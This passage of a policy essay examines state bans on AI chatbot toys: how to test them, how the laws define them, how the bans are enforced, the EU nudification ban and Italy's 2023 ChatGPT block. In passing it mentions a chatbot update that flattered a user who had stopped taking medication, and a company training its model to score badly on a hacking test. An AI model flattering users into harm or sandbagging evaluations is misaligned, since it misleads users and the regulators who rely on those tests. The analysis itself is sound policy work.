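It makes sense for the maker to bear the burden of proving this rate, since it controls the product and profits from selling it. Evidence about children's development is different, because if one toymaker paid for a large trial showing that chatbot toys do no harm, every competitor would benefit equally from the end of the ban. Each company would therefore prefer to let another one pay. A state that bans a whole category and wants this research done has to fund it itself or charge all the makers for it.

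### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a toy bear has a probability *p* of giving at least one dangerous answer in a conversation. The chance that *n* independent conversations contain no dangerous answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate compatible with such a result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 conversations with no dangerous answers, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 such conversations.

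The exact formula is better for small samples. If researchers look for an effect in 14 children, the number in the Cambridge study, and see it in none, the effect could still occur in about 19% of children.

A test of 30,000 conversations is hard to pass, even for a good toy. The table shows the chance that a toy completes the test without a failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean test |
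|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

A toy with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A regulator could allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 conversations to support the same limit. Letting makers retake the test as often as they like would be worse, because a toy exactly at the limit, with a 5% chance of passing each time, would more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts.

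At ten minutes each, 30,000 conversations would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. In practice, one program would play the child and another would mark the answers. If the marking program misses one dangerous answer in five, the testers need 37,500 conversations with no reported failure, rather than 30,000.

These limits apply only to conversations like the ones in the test. If the simulated child is a cheerful six-year-old who likes dinosaurs, 30,000 conversations without a failure are little evidence of how the toy would respond to a lonely child who asks where her dead grandmother is. Testers would need scripts based on how children really talk to these toys, with extra tests for rare but dangerous subjects.

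### Why a chatbot is harder to certify than a chemical

The CPSC's phthalates panel knew that the DINP it studied was the same substance children would be exposed to ten years later, but a company can replace a chatbot's model overnight. In 2025, according to the California Legislature, OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o after four days because the update had made the chatbot too flattering. When one user said they had stopped taking their medication, the chatbot praised them for it. An annual test could easily have missed both the change and its reversal.

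Similar conversations also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose that testers write 300 scripts and run each 100 times. If each script either always or never leads to a dangerous answer, 30,000 conversations without one provide no more evidence than 300 would. The upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers is then 1%, not the 0.01% that 30,000 independent conversations would give.

The truth is usually in between. Statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per script and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With 100 runs per script and an *r* of 0.1, the 30,000 conversations count as about 2,750 independent ones, which supports a limit of roughly one in 900. Writing new scripts helps much more than rerunning old ones.

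Short tests can also miss dangers that are more common in long conversations. Suppose a hypothetical toy has a one in 100,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer in each of its first 50 replies, and a one in 1,000 chance in each reply after that. It would give at least one dangerous answer in about one in 10,000 conversations of ten replies, but in about one in 20 conversations of 100 replies. A regulator who tested only short conversations would approve it. PIRG saw a similar pattern in the Kumma bear.

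A toy that remembers a child is harder to test, because a year of use can in effect become one conversation, and nobody can test 30,000 conversations of that length. But a toy that stops after half an hour and then forgets the conversation can go through full-length tests. Adam's Law moves chatbots in this direction, since its default settings for children turn off memory and limit sessions to an hour. Simpler toys may be duller, but a regulator can learn much more about them before they go on sale.

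Testing a chatbot for dangerous answers is easier and cheaper than testing a chemical for toxicity. A laboratory can expose a model to 30,000 simulated children without hurting anyone, and repeat the test when the model changes. But this kind of test doesn't measure slow effects on children's development.

### A specimen exit rule

The rule below is an illustration that no legislature has considered. It would apply to a ban with California's dates, from January 2027 to January 2031, and an exemption for approved research. If the home study in part 2 clears chatbot toys as a category, each toy that passes the test in part 1 may go on sale.

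1. A toy must get through 30,000 varied conversations without a serious failure. Some must be as long as the toy allows. A serious failure means sexual content, help in finding or using something dangerous, encouragement of self-harm, or advice to hide something from a parent. A maker may take the test twice a year.

The main objection is that one serious failure in 10,000 conversations is still too many, because a product that has 100,000 conversations a day would fail seriously about ten times a day. Legislators could choose a stricter limit, but showing that a product meets a limit of one in 100,000 would require 300,000 test conversations without a serious failure.

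2. Researchers run a randomised home trial with about 450 families and test the children's vocabulary after a year. The ban ends if the results rule out, with 95% confidence, a loss of more than 0.3 standard deviations. It stays if they show a loss. If they do neither, it continues for up to two years while the researchers recruit more families.

Vocabulary is easy to measure, but many supporters of the bans worry more about friendship and attachment. A child could learn plenty of words from a toy bear and still prefer it to other children. The researchers could add measures of play and social behaviour, but each extra measure makes it more likely that a harmless toy will fail one by chance.

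3. One named body approves the study's design, supervises the tests and decides whether the conditions are met. It publishes its reasons, and makers pay a fee for each test. An early version of AB 1064 would have created a state board to classify the risks of AI products for children, so California already has a draft to borrow from.

Critics would object that experts have no special authority to decide how much risk to children is acceptable. That is a good reason for legislators to set the limits and for the expert body to judge only whether a toy or study meets them.

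4. The study must start recruiting by the end of 2027 and report by the end of 2029. The body must decide by June 2030, which leaves the legislature six months to overrule it.

Public bodies miss deadlines, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission did by years with phthalates. But a rushed study could be worse than a late one, particularly if the researchers save time by not keeping track of the families in it.

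5. The maker must repeat the conversation test before it switches to a new model or substantially changes an old one. Adam's Law has a usable definition of a substantial change, which is one that "materially changes" how the chatbot works or performs. Urgent safety fixes may go out immediately, with a test within 30 days.

The company decides what counts as material or urgent, and the toymaker may not know that its supplier has changed anything. The toymaker would need a contract that fixes the version of the model, but model companies may not want to keep old versions running for a small customer.

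6. If no usable result arrives because the state failed to fund or organise the study, the ban ends on time and toys return once they pass the conversation test. If makers withheld the toys or data that the study needed, the ban continues for two years.

Supporters would object that children would suffer for the state's failure. They would be right, but if the ban continued anyway, a state could keep it in place by doing nothing. The two sides would also argue about who caused the delay, so the law should specify what data makers must hand over and by when.

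The second part needs particular care because a study can find no significant difference even when a toy is harmful, especially if the study is very small. With 178 children left in each group, the margin of error is about 0.21 standard deviations. The toy would pass only if the children who had it scored no more than about 0.09 standard deviations below the others. It would pass about 80% of the time if it had no effect, and about 2.5% of the time if it caused a loss of 0.3.

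Opponents of the bans might argue that a state should start with the conversation test and skip the ban. If dangerous answers are the only serious risk, the test alone is enough. The home study is the only part of the rule that justifies stopping sales of toys that pass the test, so a legislature that doesn't intend to fund the study has a much weaker case for a ban.

The rule also requires more evidence to lift a ban than the legislature had when it imposed one. This is defensible for a first ban of a few years, when a plausible danger and a lack of data may be all anyone has. It is harder to defend at each renewal, because by 2031 a state will have had four years to gather evidence and will be partly responsible if it still doesn't have enough.

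### What would settle the question

A regulator could check now whether the conversation test predicts how toys behave in homes. It could run 30,000 test conversations with each of ten toys still on sale in other states, then compare the results with records of real conversations from families who agree to share them. If a toy fails once in 10,000 conversations, 100,000 recorded ones would contain about ten failures, enough for a rough comparison. If the toys that do best in the test also do best in homes, a limit on test failures is a sensible condition for lifting the ban. If the test ranks the toys no better than chance, the state should look for a better test before relying on one to lift the ban.

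The same trial would show whether any current toy can pass. If none can, a rule with this limit is in effect a ban, and legislators should know that when they vote for it. Repeating the test every month for a year would show how often updates cause a toy that had passed to fail. If that happens once in several years, retesting after major changes is probably enough. If it happens every few weeks, a certificate would be out of date within weeks, and the regulator would have to replace it with continuous checks on real conversations.

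## Can a law cover the right products?

Even a strict test for chatbot toys applies only to products the law counts as chatbot toys. A maker can sometimes leave that category by changing a product's shape or software, and a child may be able to talk to the same model on a phone. How much this matters depends largely on how legislators define the banned products.

### Four ways to draw the line

- By physical form. California's ban applies to toys, and the enacted text on GovBuddy limits these to physical products for children's play. Such a ban is easy to check, but the same chatbot in a different casing may be legal.
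- By function. California defines a companion chatbot by what it can be to its user, namely something that meets social needs and keeps up a relationship. This matches the worry about attachment, but an inspector can't see it.
- By purpose. The European Union bans AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, whatever kind of product they come in.
- By capability. A law could ban any model able to do a given thing, even if its maker never meant it to. California came close with AB 1064, the vetoed bill that would have kept chatbots from minors if they were "foreseeably capable" of certain harms.

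Both state toy laws define the banned products by form and function, since they cover only toys that contain a companion chatbot. A ban based on function alone, covering the sale of companion chatbots in any form, could have taken ChatGPT off the market in California. The Assembly committee's staff point out that ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots, because many such systems use emotional language and recall earlier chats.

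A chatbot's purpose also depends on its user. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, a study of what young people typed into chatbot apps, found that they used general-purpose apps mostly as tools and companion apps mostly for role-play, but that younger users did relatively more role-play than older ones. Legislators who sort chatbots by function therefore have to decide whether to go by what the maker designed the chatbot to do or by how children use it.

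### How California's definition of a toy changed

| Version of SB 867 | What counts as a toy | For children |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, January 2026 | A product designed or intended for play | 12 or younger |
| February and May 2026 | A product the manufacturer designed or intended for play | Under 18 |
| Enacted, September 2026 | A physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play | Under 16 |

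Digital Policy Alert's *Bill prohibiting sale of toys with companion chatbots (SB 867)* gives the original age limit, which matched the one in federal toy law. By 23 February the limit was 18, according to the Senate committee's staff. The Civil Justice Association of California objected in April and June that this definition was too broad. It argued that the bill could cover many interactive products that were "not primarily designed or marketed as toys", and that makers and shops would not know which products it covered.

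This was a fair objection to the May version. Seventeen-year-olds play with drones, board games and games consoles, and the word "product" did not clearly exclude software, so a role-playing app for teenagers might have counted as a toy. Adding the word "physical" solved the problem with apps. Lowering the age to 16 helped less, because most things 17-year-olds play with also suit 15-year-olds.

Another change widened the definition. In the May version, whether a product was a toy depended on what the manufacturer had designed or intended. The enacted text also counts marketing and doesn't specify whose, so a shop's advertising alone may make an adult's desk robot count as a toy. The text also lacks the word "primarily", so the association's complaint still applies to a robot sold mostly to adults and occasionally to children.

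The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that the version of the bill with an under-18 age limit would cover tutoring tools and learning platforms. It asked legislators to use the age limits in existing toy standards instead. The enacted version excludes software-only learning platforms, but it still covers tutoring robots that can act as friends, and its age limit is still higher than the federal one.

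### The same products under three wordings

New York bans a toy if an "AI companion" is "embedded in or integrated with" it, according to the New York State Senate text. Section 1700 of the state's general business law, as enacted in 2025, defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a human-like relationship through the same three features as in AB 1064: memory of earlier sessions, unprompted questions about emotions, and continuing dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these features with "and", so on a plain reading a toy that lacks one of them is legal.

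Representative Moore's federal bill, *To prohibit the manufacture and conveyance of certain products for children* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines the banned products much more broadly, covering conversational AI whether or not it acts like a friend. It makes no exception for games, speakers or customer service. It would probably ban even the scripted Hello Barbie of 2015, because software that recognises a child's speech normally relies on machine learning.

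The table shows how the three texts apply to some typical products. Unless otherwise noted, the chatbot can talk about anything and has all three features in New York's definition.

| Product | California | New York | Moore's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking bear for three-year-olds | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| The same bear, but it never asks about feelings unprompted | Banned | Legal | Banned |
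| Plush case for a parent's phone, sold empty | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Plush case sold with the maker's own chatbot app | Unclear | Probably banned | Unclear |
| Ordinary smart speaker | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Smart speaker with a cartoon face, for six-year-olds | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Video game character that talks only about the game | Legal | Legal | Unclear if the game comes in a box |
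| Robot that teaches eight-year-olds spelling through games, and nothing else | Legal | Legal | Banned |
| Robot that befriends 14-year-olds | Banned | Legal | Legal |
| Chatbot app for a tablet | Legal | Legal | Legal |

The row for the bear that never asks about feelings is probably the most important. A maker could produce this bear with a small change to the software, and it could still remember a child, tell her it loves her and talk to her every night. If courts read New York's definition literally, many companies will presumably make that change rather than leave the state. California's definition is harder to avoid because it depends on what the chatbot is capable of, but that also makes it harder for an honest company to know whether its product is legal.

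The plush phone case is unclear because the chatbot isn't inside it. The talking bear's model isn't inside the bear either, since it runs on a server, but a court is unlikely to accept that the bear does not "include" a chatbot, because California's ban would then cover almost nothing. The argument that the product doesn't include a chatbot is stronger for the phone case, which still works as a stuffed animal without the phone. New York's phrase "integrated with" fits this product better than California's "includes" or the federal bill's "incorporates as part of". A legislature could settle the matter by counting any chatbot that the maker supplies or recommends for use with the toy.

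An ordinary smart speaker is legal because nobody designs or sells it for children's play. California's separate exclusion for speakers matters only if a speaker looks like a toy, and it doesn't cover one that keeps up a relationship with its user. Under all three texts, whether a speaker with a cartoon face is legal depends on whether children play with it or merely use it. The same test applies to a tablet made for toddlers with a chatbot installed, although the app alone would be legal.

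California's ban might cover a children's game sold on a cartridge if a character in it could discuss a child's troubles at school, because a cartridge is a physical product. The same game would be legal as a download. Legislators probably didn't intend this difference, and it shows that "physical" is a rough way to separate toys from software.

Changing the age on the label is less likely to work. Federal law considers a maker's age label only if the label is reasonable, and it also considers the product's packaging, its advertising and how buyers commonly see it. New York adopts that whole definition. A seller who prints "16+" on a teddy bear but advertises it for toddlers would gain little in either state.

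### The same model on a phone

Hinduja's objection to SB 867 would apply even if the bill's definitions were perfect. He argues that apps on phones and tablets reach far more children, far more often, and with fewer safeguards than a toy that logs every word for a parent. The comparison of safeguards is a little unfair because that toy is hypothetical. The Miko 3, a real toy that PIRG tested, gave parents a badly wrong figure for how long somebody had used it.

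His evidence about phones is a national survey he ran with Justin Patchin, a professor of criminal justice. They asked 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 how often and why they used chatbots, and whether they had experienced any of 13 kinds of harmful or unsafe interaction. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that about 60% had used a chatbot at least once or twice, and that 60% of those users had turned to one for friendship and 49% for emotional or mental health support.

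Nearly a third said a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and 23% had felt manipulated or pressured. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of research, reports that 14.7% of those surveyed said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Thirteen-year-olds reported several harms at higher rates than older teenagers did.

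Overall, 47.1% reported at least one of the 13 harms. The university describes this figure once as a share of chatbot users and once as a share of everyone surveyed. Hinduja's essay calls it a share of users, which is probably right, since otherwise about 78% of users would have reported a harm. If he is right, about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed reported one.

These are teenagers' own reports, and the harms range from feeling monitored to encouragement of suicide. Joke answers can also distort the rarer results. If one user in 20 ticked every box for fun, the true figure for encouragement of suicidal thoughts would be about 8% rather than 13%. The researchers were surprised that heterosexual teenagers reported more harm than others, because earlier research on online risks had found the opposite. The amount of use is also uncertain. A Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure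 for Mental Health* found that 28% of teenagers used chatbots daily, while Hinduja and Patchin found that 11.4% did so every day or nearly every day.

Still, the survey is good evidence that many teenagers have bad experiences with chatbots that no toy ban would cover. It is much weaker evidence of what four-year-olds do when they can't have a talking toy, because its youngest respondents were 13, older than the children New York's law is meant to protect.

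Supporters can reply that toys reach children whom phones mostly don't. The Assembly committee's staff suggest that such a toy may be a young child's first contact with the internet. A three-year-old can't type and usually needs an adult to unlock the phone and open the app. But she can talk to the app once it is open, so a parent could quite easily use a phone in place of the toy.

How much the ban achieves depends on how many children switch and what they switch to. Suppose a share *s* of the children who would have had a chatbot bear instead talk to a chatbot on a phone for the same amount of time, and an hour on the phone is *k* times as risky as an hour with the bear. The ban reduces total risk only if *s* × *k* is less than 1. If the phone is three times as risky and 5% of three-year-olds switch, the ban cuts their total risk by 85%. At the same risk ratio, if half of 12-year-olds switch,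 the ban raises their total risk by 50%.

These numbers are invented, but the share that switches almost certainly rises with age, so SB 867's original age limit of 12 was easier to defend than the final one. Rules for chatbots on phones also help a toy ban by making the alternative less risky. California's Adam's Law and New York's October act both include such rules, so Hinduja's objection is weaker against the two states' laws as a whole than against SB 867 alone.

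### The European ban on nudification apps

The European Union has banned nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic fake nude. This use of AI can move between products just as easily. The ban, the recent addition to Article 5 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that added the ban, covers realistic images, video and audio. They must show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not put an AI system on the market in either of two situations:

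- making such material is the system's intended purpose;
- the system's design or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and the company lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

For somebody who uses a system, the ban applies only if making the material is the purpose. An accidental result isn't enough.

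If ordinary users can repeatedly get a general-purpose image generator to undress people in photographs, its maker needs safeguards, even if the maker didn't intend that use. The law's preamble suggests removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. It also states that the ban should not prevent companies from developing a system's technical ability to generate images. The law therefore bans apps built for nudification but allows a general-purpose model to stay on sale if its safeguards are good enough.

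The European Parliament's position in March already exempted companies with effective safeguards, according to Slaughter and May's *AI omnibus update* (2026). The final law also requires the result to be foreseeable and reproducible, so a single unusual image doesn't make a product illegal. But it sets no acceptable failure rate. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble allows ones that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A company whose filter fails once in 10,000 attempts can't tell from the text whether it complies. The European Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, which may clarify this.

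In *Targeted and Ignored*, an October 2026 policy brief, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues show what a ban of this kind can miss. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the women. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images live on these sites. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool.

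A gateway page generates nothing itself, so it is doubtful whether its owner puts an AI system on the market. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover such pages and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The law already covers a business that adapts such a model to make fake nudes of people. But someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a "deployer", the AI Act's term for a user with legal duties. The case of a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore falls mostly under criminal law.

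The European Commission has also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop nudification apps from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It made those requests under a different law, the Digital Services Act, because the ban covers AI systems rather than app stores.

A legislature could write a similar rule that bans the sale of AI systems intended as companions for children under 13 and requires safeguards in any other AI system that could easily become one. This rule would cover the bear, the phone case, the cartoon speaker and the tablet app without banning ChatGPT.

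People can usually agree on whether a picture shows a naked person, and the EU law lists the body parts, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a chatbot has become a child's companion. A rule on companion chatbots would probably need to list specific features, as New York's definition does, and makers would then design their products to fall outside the list.

### Whether a capability can be the category

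A ban by capability could, for example, forbid the sale of any model that can break into computer systems, regardless of the product or its purpose. Companies have recently tried to limit single abilities of their models. They did so voluntarily and without stopping any sales, but their attempts give some idea of how such a law might work.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Moonshot did this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the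 improvement.

Much of the rest presumably came from the model's general skill at programming, since finding a flaw to exploit is much like finding a flaw to repair. A legislature that wanted to ban "models that can hack" would have to set a maximum test score. With a limit of 85%, Moonshot could have sold the new model but not the version without the removal. With a limit of 50%, it could have sold neither. The score also depends on the test and on how hard the testers try, and a company could train its model to do badly on that test.

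OpenAI and Anthropic took a different approach after finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. They told the US government about the weaknesses. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research.

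Moonshot tried to make its model worse at something, while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to control what people use their models' ability for. Banning the sale of every model with that ability would be much blunter. Cryptographers need to find weaknesses to fix them, so the ban would take a useful tool away from defenders. It would also cover most of the strongest general-purpose models, whatever else customers used them for, so it would in effect ban the sale of advanced AI.

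A law can define a product category by a capability if companies can remove that capability without spoiling the rest of the product, and if outsiders can check that it is gone. Hacking ability is hard to remove without spoiling the rest. Companionship may be easier, at least under definitions that require a relationship over several conversations, because a company can switch off a chatbot's memory and still sell a chatbot that answers questions. But most of today's chatbots could be companions with memory on, so a ban on that capability would amount to a rule about settings, which a legislature could write directly.

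### Measuring what the bans miss

The quickest check on the definitions would be inexpensive: ask ten product lawyers to decide separately which products each law bans, from a list of the 50 or so AI toys on Amazon and some speakers, games, tablets and learning robots. If the lawyers agree on nearly all of them, the Civil Justice Association was wrong about the enacted text. If they disagree on one product in five, the legislature should amend the definition before honest companies withdraw legal products and less careful ones risk selling banned ones.

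The home trial described earlier could measure substitution if researchers also recorded how often children in both groups talked to chatbots on phones and tablets. Suppose 10% of the children with a chatbot bear did so, compared with 25% of those with an ordinary bear. With 178 children in each group, the trial would almost certainly detect the difference. Researchers should recruit enough children of different ages to compare them. If hardly any four-year-olds switch but most 11-year-olds do, a ban makes sense if it covers only toys for the youngest children, but not if it extends to 16.

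To assess the European ban, Shultz and colleagues could repeat their search of the same 200 sites at the end of 2027, adding any new sites that have replaced them. If there are fewer tools and fewer gateway pages, a ban based on purpose can work even when the technology is easy to copy. If the pages now link instead to tools built on open-weight models, the EU will need to act against the sites, as the brief recommends.

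A government laboratory could use Moonshot's model to test whether a removed capability stays removed. It could retrain a copy on material about cyberattacks and record how much time and money it takes to bring the score back to 90%. If a few hundred dollars is enough, a law that allows the sale of such a model because its maker removed the capability would give little protection. If it takes millions, a limit on that capability might be worth writing into law.

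## Can the ban be enforced, and will it survive in court?

Even a well-defined ban does little unless somebody notices when a company breaks it. California leaves this mostly to families and New York to the attorney general, and neither law funds inspections.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Under California's toy law, only an injured person can sue, for at least $1,000 per violation, according to the Assembly committee's June analysis. The easiest injury to prove is probably a burn or a cut after a toy told a child where to find matches or knives. A parent who paid $100 for an illegal toy could also argue that she lost the money, though a judge may doubt this if she knew what she was buying and her child likes it. Supporters worry most about slow damage to a child's speech or friendships, but that would be the hardest injury to sue over because no parent could show that the toy caused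 it.

New York's penalty of up to $15,000 a day doesn't depend on an injury. Suppose a seller ships 200 bears into the state and makes $15 on each, for a total of $3,000. If the seller faces the maximum penalty for one day, breaking the law is profitable on average unless the chance of being penalized is above 20%. If the penalty covers 30 days, that threshold falls to about 0.7%. In California, the same 200 sales might lead to no lawsuits, or to a class action for $200,000.

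The California and New York schemes are more similar than they look, because public lawyers in both states could also use broader laws. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general and district attorneys seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business act, which probably includes selling a banned toy. New York's attorney general can sue any business that repeatedly breaks the law. That may fill a gap in the New York State Senate text, which provides penalties only against an "operator", a term that might not include an ordinary shop. A court could order the shop to stop the sales and repay customers, though the $15,000 penalty might not apply.

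New York's attorney general, Letitia James, promised at the signing to enforce the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). But her office has many other laws to enforce, and the toy law comes with no extra staff.

### Who would notice a violation

So far, campaigners and journalists have found most of the bad toys. In Britain, the campaign group Alliance 4 Children tested a plush bunny that gave sexual answers to a tester posing as a toddler. Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that the government was investigating and that Amazon was removing the toy after the newspaper's enquiries.

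The chatbot bunny was back on sale after only about 48 hours, campaigners say in Mortimer (2026), *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*. A different seller had listed it, and Amazon removed that listing too, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). A ban on the whole category makes relisted toys easier to remove, because Amazon's staff only have to see that the product is a chatbot toy, without establishing that it is the same bunny or that it is dangerous.

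Foreign sellers are the hardest to punish. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay on 23 November found that little-known third-party vendors sold most of the toys (Verghese, 2026, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop*). New York could win a judgment against a company in Shenzhen and never collect it. Customs officers don't enforce state bans, so a parcel from abroad can reach a family in Brooklyn without anyone checking it.

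Marketplaces are a much better target because they have American assets and can remove thousands of listings at once. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to suspend all chatbot toys likely to be used by children under 16, warn past buyers and offer refunds. By 2 December Amazon was removing most of the toys (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). Two days later eBay said it would remove them worldwide, while Amazon's removal covered only the United States and Canada (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*).

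Both companies acted within two weeks of the letter and before either ban began. This is good evidence that a few companies can quickly remove most of the supply, but weaker evidence that laws make them do it, because PIRG and NBC News had just published embarrassing tests and Christmas was coming. The laws probably had some influence, since Amazon told KQED that it would not sell the toys in California once the ban there takes effect (*Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*).

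Amazon's removal also missed a few toys, according to Rachel Franz of the advocacy group Fairplay, and AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Amazon now requires brands to get its approval before they sell AI toys, so it may allow some back on sale in other states.

### What a shop has to know

The California Retailers Association asked legislators to punish a shop only if it "knowingly" sold a banned toy, arguing that this would hold bad actors accountable and protect retailers who act in good faith. It pointed to California's warranty law, which has heavier penalties for sellers who knowingly break it. The enacted text, as posted on GovBuddy, does not include the word "knowingly."

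The request for a "knowingly" standard was reasonable for a small shop. A box labeled "interactive friend" may contain a bear with 200 recorded phrases or one connected to a large language model, and a shopkeeper can't easily tell which. Without that standard, a careful shop has to get a written guarantee from its supplier or stop selling talking toys from companies it doesn't know.

Supporters of the ban may see that as an advantage. Under a "knowingly" standard, a marketplace could also avoid liability by not checking what its sellers offer. A compromise would hold a shop liable if it should have known, or if it kept selling a toy for more than two days after someone reported it. A letter like the coalition's, with its list of products, would then have legal force.

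It is less clear whether a marketplace "sells" a toy that belongs to someone else. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for a defective laptop battery from a third-party seller, partly because Amazon had stored it, shipped it and taken the payment. That case was about injuries from defective products, but a court might reason the same way about banned toys.

### Toys that change after the sale

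Families may keep the toys they own, but the bans make no exception for second-hand sales. A parent who sells a child's old chatbot bear online breaks both California's and New York's laws, though New York's attorney general would struggle to classify that parent as an operator. Lawsuits over such sales seem very unlikely. If eBay keeps to its new policy, it will do more than either law to prevent these sales.

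A ban on new sales could also disable some toys that the laws let families keep, because a toymaker that can no longer sell in two large states may decide that its servers aren't worth running. In late 2024, the company behind Moxie, an $800 robot companion for children, ran out of money and warned families that the robot would stop talking when its servers closed.

Software updates, which Children Now (2026) gave as a reason for the ban, also make it harder to enforce. Suppose a company sells a toy bear that plays recorded stories, then adds a chatbot through an update. On a literal reading of California's text, nobody sold a toy that "includes" a companion chatbot, because the bear didn't have one when the family bought it. New York's attorney general could at least argue that the company became an operator when it switched the chatbot on, and that the update amounted to manufacturing or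 distributing a chatbot toy.

A company could also sell the same robot everywhere and switch off its chatbot in the two states. This may be practical for the Miko 3, since PIRG's researchers found that its chatbot could be disabled entirely, according to Giella. The robot would probably be legal if the chatbot stayed off. But if a parent could turn it on by choosing "Nevada" in a menu, the company would still be selling a chatbot toy. An inspector would have to set up the toy at home and check it again after a few months, which is much more work than checking store shelves.

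### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Governments have more experience blocking chatbots than banning chatbot toys. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy.

Less than two weeks later, the authority published its conditions for lifting the order in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*. By 30 April OpenAI had to:

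- publish a clear notice about how it used people's data, and show it to Italians before they signed up;
- ask new and returning users their age and keep out those who said they were under 18;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- let people correct or erase false information about themselves, and object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT.

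OpenAI had later deadlines for two harder tasks, running a public information campaign (15 May) and introducing a system that actually verified ages (30 September).

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 17 days after the authority had set the conditions. OpenAI had added the notices and a form for opting out of training, but still had to run the information campaign and introduce age verification, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. An order with written conditions and one responsible company can therefore get quick results, but in this case they were mostly notices and forms. OpenAI could introduce age verification, the condition most relevant to children, after it had its Italian users back.

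### What Italians lost, and how many got round the block

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared how activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, changed when the block began for about 1,800 Italian programmers and about 6,400 in Austria and France. Comparing the changes was meant to cancel out anything that affected all three countries. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

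This result was fragile. Only about 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a given day, so the drop meant that about a dozen fewer Italians published one each day. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, then replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more than 36,000 programmers and added Spain to the comparison. Experienced programmers did no less overall, though they got slightly less routine work done. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer spent time correcting ChatGPT's mistakes. Another paper, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week. These estimates are too far apart to prove whether banning an AI product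 does much economic harm. The Italian block also involved the much weaker models of 2023, and programmers could still use other AI tools.

The evidence of evasion is more consistent. People usually got around the block with a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point index, than the 2023 paper's model predicted from other EU countries. Over the week, they averaged 21 points higher. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by roughly 10%, but ordinary use of Tor hardly changed.

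The searches show that many adults looked for a way round the block within days, but not how many succeeded. The fall in searches after the first day could mean that people had found a way in or that they had given up.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

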